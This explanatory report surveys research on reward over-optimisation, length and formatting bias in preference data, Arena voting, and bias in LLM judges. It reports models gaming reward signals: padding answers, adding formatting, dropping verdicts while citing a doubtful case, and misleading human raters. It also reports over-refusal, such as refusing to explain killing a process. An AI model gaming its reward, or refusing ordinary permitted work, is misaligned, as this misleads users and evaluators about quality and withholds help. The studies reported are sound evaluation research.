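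At another point in the project, over-optimisation was obvious from the models' replies, without a second score. Many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising any user who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Lambert describes similar behaviour in models released in 2023, which refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Lambert attributes this to the companies' choices of data and guidelines as much as to RLHF itself.

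### The same pattern without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also leads to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

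Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a loose constraint, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. IPO deteriorated less than the other two methods. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, so the data don't settle which curve describes the rise and fall.

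Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this happens because preference pairs provide too little information about answers outside the data. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B remain equally likely. A model that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does a model that gives each one time in a thousand and otherwise gives C, an answer nobody has judged. In a small artificial example, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

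A developer watching the training statistics might not notice the overshoot, because for DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model separated preferred from rejected answers had little or no relation to its win rate. The win rate is also a proxy, since it depends on GPT-4's judgments. The experiment shows that DPO can overshoot by the standards of a strong automatic judge, but it does not show that readers found the later summaries worse.

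### How much of the gain was length

The experiments so far show that scores and quality diverge, but not what the model has learned to do instead. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied answer length in *A Long Way to Go*. They applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three sets of preference data: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to open-ended questions; Stack, in which votes on a technical forum decided the preferred answer; and RLCD, in which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies.

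Answers became longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from the added length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into length ranges 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward in each range before and after training. The average would rise within ranges if the model had learned to write better answers at a given length, whereas answers would mostly move into the longer ranges if it had only learned to write more.

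| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low, because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few fell into the same length groups as the old ones. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter. The share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack is the exception, perhaps because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

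The last row of the table comes from a cruder experiment. Singhal and colleagues threw away the learned reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The formula scores an answer by how close its length is to a target, which was set at 156 for WebGPT. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and one that is 50% shorter or longer scores 0.5. Models trained on this formula did about as well as models trained on the learned reward. Each dataset had 500 test prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

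The judges in this comparison were language models imitating human annotators, and they may prefer long answers, but that preference can't fully explain the result. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. On WebGPT this won only 48% of comparisons, although its answers were longer than those of the model trained on length (141 tokens against 118). The length-only reward also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without the KL penalty. They guess that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to add descriptive content instead. If so, some of the extra length was useful. The result still reflects poorly on the learned reward models, which were trained on thousands of preferences and did no better than a one-line formula.

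The WebGPT preference data leaned only slightly towards length, with the longer answer preferred 55.7% of the time. Yet when the reward model scored several answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this exaggeration to the way reward models learn. On most pairs, the model gave the two answers similar scores throughout training. The pairs on which it became confident were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. After training, it picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always choosing the longer one.

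### Lists, bold text and the source of the pairs

Chattiness also includes formatting, which a model can usually add more easily than it can improve an answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also showed that a developer could give a reward model a significant bias towards a format by making less than 1% of the preference data favour it. Best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of DPO then exploited that bias.

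The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why so little data is enough. If a reward model adds a fixed bonus for bold text, the bonus cancels out in any pair where both answers use bold or neither does, so those pairs don't affect the estimate of its size. If 1,000 pairs out of 100,000 differ in their use of bold, their answers are otherwise equal, and the bold answer won 900 times, the best-fitting bonus is log(900/100), or 2.2 points, however many other pairs there are. A real reward model is more complicated, but a small share of its data can likewise contain a consistent preference that the rest doesn't counteract.

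Developers can introduce a bias like this without meaning to. Many now use language models to write both answers in a pair, and a cheap recipe from 2025 does without a judge as well: it takes one large and one small model from the same family and always labels the large model's answer as preferred. The larger model does usually write better answers. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit of the larger model then becomes a clue to the label. If the two models use some feature of style in fractions p and q of their answers, a guesser who looks only at that feature can pick the preferred answer with accuracy

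1/2 + |p − q|/2

If the large model uses bold headings 90% of the time and the small one 30%, a guesser that checks only for headings will pick the large model's response 80% of the time. More data of the same kind will not help, because the new pairs will contain the same pattern.

Curci and colleagues started with a DPO dataset in which many models had written the answers and a language model had ranked them. They then made new versions, each rewritten entirely by a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised the average benchmark score of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Models trained on single-pair data became much better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but this did not improve their average benchmark scores.

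For some pairs of models, length helped distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model wrote a longer answer than the 9-billion-parameter version 87% of the time. The OLMo pairs had no such tendency and still gave poor results, so the researchers looked at formatting in answers to mathematics problems. They used a simple classifier based on 11 features, such as bold text and hash signs, but not length. Given one preferred and one rejected answer at random, it ranked them correctly 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

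This is good evidence that the clue exists but weaker evidence that it caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to remove the stylistic differences from such varied data and train again. Instead, they drew answers from nine models, still without a judge. Average scores improved over the single-pair versions for three of the four models they trained but stayed well below those from the original data. A judge had also ranked the answers in the original data, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

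### Approval and correctness

For tasks with a known right answer, researchers can compare what people approve of with what is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training raised human approval more than it raised correctness. A simulated gold reward model can't measure this gap, because a gold model trained on those people's judgements would count the extra approval as success.

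In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. The reward climbed steadily during training, while the number of correct answers on a 320-question test fell from 160, which is what guessing would achieve, to 23 (from 50% to 7.2%). The answers looked more like a lawyer's work, with about ten times as many citations and legal terms as before. One apparent case, *Boxx v. Long*, turned up five times in a sample of 84 answers.

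The fall of 0.43 happened because the model mostly stopped giving a verdict, not because its legal reasoning collapsed. Before training, 90% of its replies ended with the required yes-or-no line, and afterwards 11% did. When it did answer, it was right about 66% of the time, up from 56%, but the later figure is based on only 35 replies, too few to show any improvement.

Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as "strategic abstention", but they acknowledge that the limit on reply length could also explain it. The experiment cut every reply off at 256 tokens, while the reward increased with length up to about 308 words. By the second half of training, the average reply was 250 tokens long. The verdict was supposed to come last, so the limit probably cut it off in many replies. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would settle the question, but they have not done so. The model exploited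 the reward under either explanation, but only abstention would suggest that it had learned to avoid committing to a verdict.

The length-only reward in *A Long Way to Go*, which seemed to work, stopped increasing at a modest target length, and the judges were asked which answer they preferred. Sahoo and Shenk instead rewarded length beyond what the model could fit in, then checked whether the answer was right. They wrote the reward formula themselves and tested it on one model with one random seed. Their experiment shows what can happen when a reward contains only surface features. A reward model trained on human preferences normally also contains some information about quality, which is why the gold score in Gao's experiments rose before it fell.

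### Whether larger models over-optimise less

The chat models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, except for Anthropic's, which went up to 52 billion. Bai et al. and Gao et al. both found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation.

Results conflict on whether the size of the chat model itself affects over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, by contrast, the 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it and, with IPO, hardly did so at all. The smaller models also relied more on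 length, which suggests that a model relies on simple features when it lacks the capacity to learn subtler ones.

If that trend continued, the largest models would gain the least from padding their answers, but Lambert's example of a chatty answer came from a 70-billion-parameter model. A more capable model may also find flaws in a reward model that a small one would miss, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may stop applying once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy. None of these experiments tested a model capable enough to show whether that happens.

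## What human voters reward: length, formatting, tone and truth

In the training experiments, much of a model's chattiness came from preference data. Such data, like Arena's votes, record what people chose but not why. A voter who picks the longer of two answers may want the extra detail, or may take length as a sign of quality without reading to the end. Researchers can still estimate how strongly each feature of style correlates with winning, because Arena keeps the answers along with the votes.

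### Adding style to the Arena formula

LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published *Does style matter?* in August 2024. It starts with two odd results in the ranking: GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger models, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. LMSYS responded with *style control*, a statistical adjustment that estimates a model's score with length and formatting held equal.

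The ordinary ranking depends only on the difference between two models' scores, *a* and *b*. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The four z's are the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. LMSYS measures each one as a share of the total:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

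Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS puts the four features on a common scale and finds the model scores and coefficients (the γ's) that together best fit all the votes.

Suppose model A beats model B in 70 of 100 votes where A's answer is twice as long, and in 50 of 100 where the answers are equally long. A's overall win rate is 60%, which the ordinary rating formula converts to a 70-point lead. If the formula also includes length, the best fit gives the two models equal scores and a positive coefficient for length. This adjustment works only because the difference in length varies. If A's answers were always twice as long as B's, it would be impossible to tell from the votes between them alone whether A won because of length or quality.

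LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length was the dominant factor. Adding formatting to the regression hardly changed the coefficient for length, but adding length reduced the coefficient for lists by almost three-quarters. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so when the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists includes part of length's effect.

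If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, being one unit longer than its rival multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.28. Between two equally good models, this gives the longer answer a 56% win rate, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. The same advantage in lists is equivalent to about 5 points. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time.

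### Which models rose and fell

When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th in the overall ranking, and xAI's small model, Grok-2-mini, dropped from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. LMSYS also wrote in its announcement that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall table lists the model 6th both before and after the adjustment. On the harder prompts, the model rose from 4th to 3rd.

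Formatting mattered more for some models than the average coefficients suggest. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight.

On the harder prompts, the two small models fell further than any others LMSYS listed. This fits the idea that style is easier to improve than ability, but doesn't prove it, because the analysis is observational, as LMSYS acknowledges. For example, an answer to a reasoning question that works through each step is both longer and more likely to be right. The regression then attributes to length votes that were due to the reasoning, and a model that explains its work well loses points it deserved. Confidence is also not one of the four features the regression adjusts for, so a model that wins votes by sounding confident keeps that advantage. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which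 could settle how much length and formatting themselves affect votes.

### Emojis and tone

In 2025 Arena added the number of emojis and the chatbot's tone to the style features in its regression. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the mood of the user's messages.

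Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking under this adjustment, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left formatting out of the regression.

Arena also published win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 100-point rating lead would also produce a 64% win rate. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except the merely negative. These win rates are unadjusted, so part of the gap could arise because the better models of 2025 were also more cheerful.

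Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". A harsh reply to that prompt is a good answer, but a regression that controls for tone would partly discount it.

### A check on another platform

Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, found a similar preference for length among a different set of users. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally offers users a blind comparison between the model they are already using and another model. Users have some reason to choose carefully, because the conversation continues from the answer they pick.

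An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, ranked first before adjustment. Once Scale controlled for length, it fell to fourth and GPT-5 Chat took first place.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers when Scale called them through the API, and they ranked low. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th, but controlling for length and loading time as well left it in 9th.

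More surprisingly, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they associate a longer wait with more thought, but adds that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Arena votes. Among models with equal benchmark scores, voters liked the slower "reasoning" models less, which Caoui attributes to impatience. The two analyses use different platforms and controls, so both could be right about their own users. But neither varied the delay at random, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation for an association in either direction.

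### When the longer answer is wrong

None of these regressions accounts for whether the answers were true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied accuracy directly by planting errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions, then checked and edited them by hand. Half of the versions were about 100 words and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar of an English learner. One answer with major errors, on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

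In Wu and Aji's study, 377 crowd workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk made 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people judged 200 of the same pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, but they qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not specialist knowledge of the questions. The ratings below use the same 400-point scale as Arena and start from 1,000.

| Type of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
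|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. The longer answers with major errors therefore rated 55 points above the short correct ones. A 66-point gap means that a crowd worker would choose a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors about 59% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

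The study is best known for finding that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The crowd's ratings clearly support the result for short answers. They give weaker support to the result for ungrammatical ones, because long answers with major errors scored only 10 points above long ungrammatical answers, a gap that could easily be chance, and scored below the misspelt ones.

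The experts, by contrast, rated answers with major errors 270 points lower, about twice the drop from halving an answer's length. They rated long answers with major errors below both the short correct answers and the long ungrammatical ones. A single minor error made little difference. The expert ratings are rough, however, because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 comparisons, and chance could produce a gap of 100 points.

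Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even on accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963, so they had mostly failed to notice the errors, rather than noticing them and preferring the answers anyway. The experts were much better at telling the two apart.

Time may explain some of the difference. The crowd workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds, but reading two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds at an ordinary pace, and checking a fact takes longer. The experts spent about two minutes on each pair.

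### Checking two million claims

Wu and Aji used invented errors, so their study cannot show how often real answers are wrong. In July 2026 Arena published an audit of factual claims in its users' conversations. It covered more than 2 million claims. Over 1.3 million came from about 130,000 comparisons in the ordinary text ranking, and more than 700,000 came from about 40,000 in a separate ranking for models that can search the web.

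Arena drew comparisons at random and split each answer into single claims. It kept only claims that were objective, unambiguous and could be checked online. The age of the American president qualifies, for example, but whether the president is doing a good job does not. Search agents then looked for evidence on each claim and estimated the probability that it was true. Arena adjusted these probabilities using claims with verified labels.

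The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the comparison on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win:

factuality result for A = 1 / (1 + e^−(t_A − t_B)/T)

Here t_A and t_B are the two averages, and T is a constant that Arena chose to make these results vary about as much as the human votes do. If T were 0.1, a lead of ten percentage points would count as 73% of a win.

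An answer that contains no checkable claims can't lose on factuality in Arena's results. It ties if the other answer's claims are true overall and wins if they are false overall. If neither answer contains a checkable claim, Arena drops the comparison from the factuality results.

Finally, Arena fits one score per model to the votes and the factuality results together. With a factuality weight of *w*, the fit minimises

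(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factuality results

plus a small technical penalty. The default *w* is 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this is enough to keep an unreliable model away from the top while still respecting what people prefer. At launch, visitors had to switch the adjustment on, and the standard ranking continued to use votes alone.

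About 87% of the claims in text answers were true, and 89% in search answers. But search answers averaged nearly ten claims and text answers five, so search answers contained more false claims, roughly one per answer compared with two for every three text answers. Models were most reliable on mathematics and least reliable on legal and government questions. Arena admits that its checking is "very pedantic", and many of these errors may be trivial.

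Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost score as the factuality weight rose. Some of this drop would happen with any second measure that correlates only weakly with the first. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and a model is two standard deviations above average with voters. Its expected factuality is then 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a 25% weight on factuality lowers its combined score from 2 to about 1.65, even though the model is expected to be more factual than average.

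Differences between companies are more informative. As the weight increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models held steady or rose, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Nearly every company's scores with voters had risen over time, but only OpenAI had also steadily improved on factuality. The most factual Gemini models were still the 2.5 series, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the first Opus model to beat version 4.5, from November 2025, on factuality.

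For Google and Anthropic, the proxy kept rising while one part of the target stayed roughly level. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so would improvements in coding or following instructions, which voters value and the audit does not measure.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' voter scores and their factuality scores, and describes the two as largely independent. The scoring rules explain some of this, since a refusal can't lose on factuality but usually loses the vote. Long answers may also please voters while containing more mistakes. A more direct test, which Arena did not report, would count how often voters preferred an answer with a serious error to one without.

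### Who votes, and how carefully

LMArena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without saying how many belong to each group. Votes in the 2025 data came in over 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English, and about a quarter of the prompts involved coding. LMArena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors and had collected 82 million votes from 700 million conversations. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so many people evidently come to use the free models and vote only sometimes or never.

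Scale knows more about its users, who have verified accounts. Their median age is 31, nearly 89% have been to college, and about 60% have taken part in three comparisons or fewer. This young, educated group still favoured length. The French government's arena collects no such information. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe more than 250,000 votes from a mostly French-speaking public. They warn that length, confidence and emojis may sway votes and that some users may not read both answers, but they do not estimate the size of these effects.

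Evidence on reading time is even weaker. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, asserts that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and then click, but it gives no timing data. It also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, but Surge does not explain how it selected the votes or counted ties.

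Surge AI's examples are easy to check. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, published in 2026, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer gave a plan with sample portfolios and a growth table, while the losing answer explained that the goal was impossible. These cases show that voters sometimes reward confident but false answers, but Surge chose them to make that point, so they can't show how often it happens.

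All these companies have money at stake. LMArena began selling evaluation services to AI developers in September 2025 and promised to apply the same method to every publicly released model regardless of commercial interest. Its annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026, and that business depends on customers trusting the votes. Arena's evidence that votes largely miss factual accuracy is more credible because it runs against this interest. Surge has a rival ranking, Antidote, in which paid experts judge the answers.

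### Whether a preference for style is a mistake

Lambert defends style as part of an answer's value. Arena agrees in its factuality announcement that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", but is more concerned that polish will hide an answer's errors.

Caoui goes further by treating votes as evidence of real tastes, as an economist might treat purchases. By this method, the value users get from chat models rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. For the average user, better capabilities account for 61% of the gain, and text that users like better accounts for much of the rest. For practical advice, nearly half of the gain comes from tone, readability and formatting.

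Caoui finds that voters' tastes vary with the prompt in sensible ways. Formatting helps most when people want information or practical guidance, and complex language helps in mathematics and coding but usually hurts in practical advice. If voters just clicked on whatever looked most impressive, their tastes would probably vary less. But voters strongly disliked tentative answers, and Caoui's method counts assertiveness as a benefit even when the honest answer is uncertain.

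Critics see the same votes as errors of judgement. The software blogger Sean Goedecke argues that people give style too much weight. He says longer answers seem slightly better because they contain more facts, and he regards including more facts as purely a stylistic choice. The two sides therefore disagree about whether extra facts are content or style. An extra fact is padding unless it is true and useful to the reader, and a regression that measures length in tokens cannot separate padding from content.

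A randomised trial could measure how much style changes votes by showing voters the same content at different lengths or with different formatting. Testing whether the voters were right would require the same people to choose again after reading slowly, seeing the errors marked or using the answer for its purpose. If they still preferred the longer answer, it would be hard to call that preference a mistake. Surge proposes asking which answer a person would still be glad to have a month later. Antidote approximates this with experts who submit problems from their own past and often know how things turned out.

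Wu and Aji's experiment comes closest to such a test, and it partly supports each side. The experts, with two minutes per pair, rated the 100-word version above the 50-word version for all six types of answer, so this preference isn't just a product of haste. However, the experts chose longer answers less often than any other judges did. The crowd was very tolerant of major errors and the experts much less so, which suggests that quick voters would change many of their choices if they knew about the errors.

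None of this justifies an answer 1,500 words longer than its rival, since no one has repeated the experiment at that length. Arena argues that people would usually prefer a detailed answer that is 90% true to a sparse one that is entirely true, except when the stakes are extremely high. That may hold when readers can recognise which parts are false, but Wu and Aji's crowd workers mostly could not recognise false statements.

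## Tests of language models used as judges

An LLM judge receives both answers in full, whereas a human voter may stop reading after a few lines. It is also cheap enough that researchers can test it on thousands of edited answers and measure how much its verdicts depend on style.

### How a verdict becomes a score

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The judge, originally GPT-4, marks every reply out of ten, and a model's score is its average mark. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the judge instead compares the model's answer to each question with a baseline model's answer, and the score is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and its later version corrects for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions, which gives a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about four percentage points.

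Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two leading models score 2,000 answers, or about 4 cents an answer. They estimate that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, or at least $2.50 an answer, with three people each spending two to three minutes on every answer at $25 an hour. At the models' price, scoring a model's answers to all 500 Arena-Hard questions would cost about $20. Votes on Arena are free but take days to collect.

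Developers trusted these scores because they matched human choices fairly well. Yang and colleagues cite MT-Bench figures in which GPT-4 agreed with people 80–85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (81–82%). *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard and Arena's ranking on hard prompts.

Raw agreement is a flattering measure, however, because two judges who choose at random between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

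kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so if chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 65% gives a kappa of 0.30. In a test of 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments, Norman (2026) found that this correction lowered the MT-Bench agreement figures by 33 to 41 points. It would also lower the figures for agreement between people, so the drop doesn't show that the judges are worse than people.

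### When the judge also supplies the training data

According to LMArena in October 2024, most language models learn from an LLM judge or a reward model that stands in for human preference. Developers want the most reliable model available both to write or label the training data and to grade the result, so they often use the same model for both. Li and colleagues note that many projects used GPT-4 this way.

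To measure the effect of this overlap, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge contests between the resulting "students". For each student they computed

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average is over its own teacher and the rival student's teacher. The leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the leakage score is 20%.

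| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Two evenly matched students would produce a score of 23.6% if each won 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher. GPT-4o and Llama hardly favoured their own students over each other's, perhaps because they rate similar answers highly. If so, a developer who trains on one company's model and tests with another's may still get biased scores.

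The teachers wrote the training answers in those experiments. When Li and colleagues used the teachers only to choose between pairs of answers and trained with DPO, the leakage score fell to 5.2%, roughly a 53% to 47% split of wins. A judge's preferences passed to the student much more weakly through labels than through written answers, at least in a single round of training. Leakage also fell to 8.9% when the judges were models closely related to the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related.

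The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers when asked. A small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so the students had evidently picked up recognisable habits. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, another model rewrote the answers to remove either their style or their formatting while keeping the meaning. Each change cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. Removing particular wording reduced it slightly less.

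When such a student earns a high score from its teacher, the developer can publish that score as evidence of a better model.

### Changing the style and counting the verdicts

A judge might favour long answers because they are often better. To separate style from quality, researchers take pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one. They edit the style, keep the content as constant as they can, and count how many of the judge's verdicts change.

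Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used this design for JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They drew 500 human-labelled pairs for each bias. For biases of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one, so that a judge might see a short good answer beside a long bad one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the edited pairs, and the researchers discarded those in which it no longer chose the better answer. Their main measure is

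bias sensitivity = correct verdicts that became wrong / all verdicts that were correct before the edit

This leaves out questions the judge got wrong from the start, where the cause might be a lack of knowledge. The table gives bias sensitivity for six of the 18 judges. The last two are reward models, which score one answer at a time and so can't be affected by answer order.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Order of answers |
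|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 52.8% |
| Auto-J 13B, fine-tuned as a judge | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 15.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | – |

General-purpose models that reason before answering did much better than GPT-3.5 and small models fine-tuned to judge, though length still misled o4-mini in almost a third of cases. The two reward models were equally accurate on unedited pairs, at about 83%, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either one, but one was twice as sensitive as the other across all the biases that applied to them.

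Bias sensitivity counts only the correct verdicts that become wrong. Across all 12 biases, the edits made 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, which is worse than guessing. Much of Claude's sensitivity was therefore instability, whereas GPT-3.5 was swayed by the style.

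Gemini's screening probably makes the judges look better than they are. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed. Some of the rest may have failed because the rewriting damaged the better answer, but others may have misled Gemini in the way that Zhou and colleagues wanted to study.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that nobody has listed. A "teacher" model adds a known bias to the worse answer in each pair, and the judge under study chooses an answer and explains its choice. The teacher reads the explanations of the wrong verdicts and proposes new biases, and the researchers keep those that raise the judge's error rate on a separate test. One was a tendency to overvalue unusual information. Across seven small open models, the new biases raised error rates by 6.9 points on average, and by 11.1 points on mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest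 mistakes.

Length alone had a much larger effect. On another test, when the teacher roughly doubled the length of the worse answers, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and that of a Mistral model from 34.7% to 65.7%. Cutting the same answers back to about their original length lowered the error rates to 24.6% and 29.9%. Truncated answers may look unfinished, which would make them easier to reject, but the comparison suggests that the extra text caused most of the increase in errors.

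Lai and colleagues also built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and the best of five strong judges, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, 20.4% of the time. These error rates don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers made 6,200 edited pairs and kept only those that another strong model, Qwen3-32B, had misjudged in both orders. After people checked these, 1,178 remained. The test is useful for comparing judges and for showing that pairs that mislead one model often mislead others.

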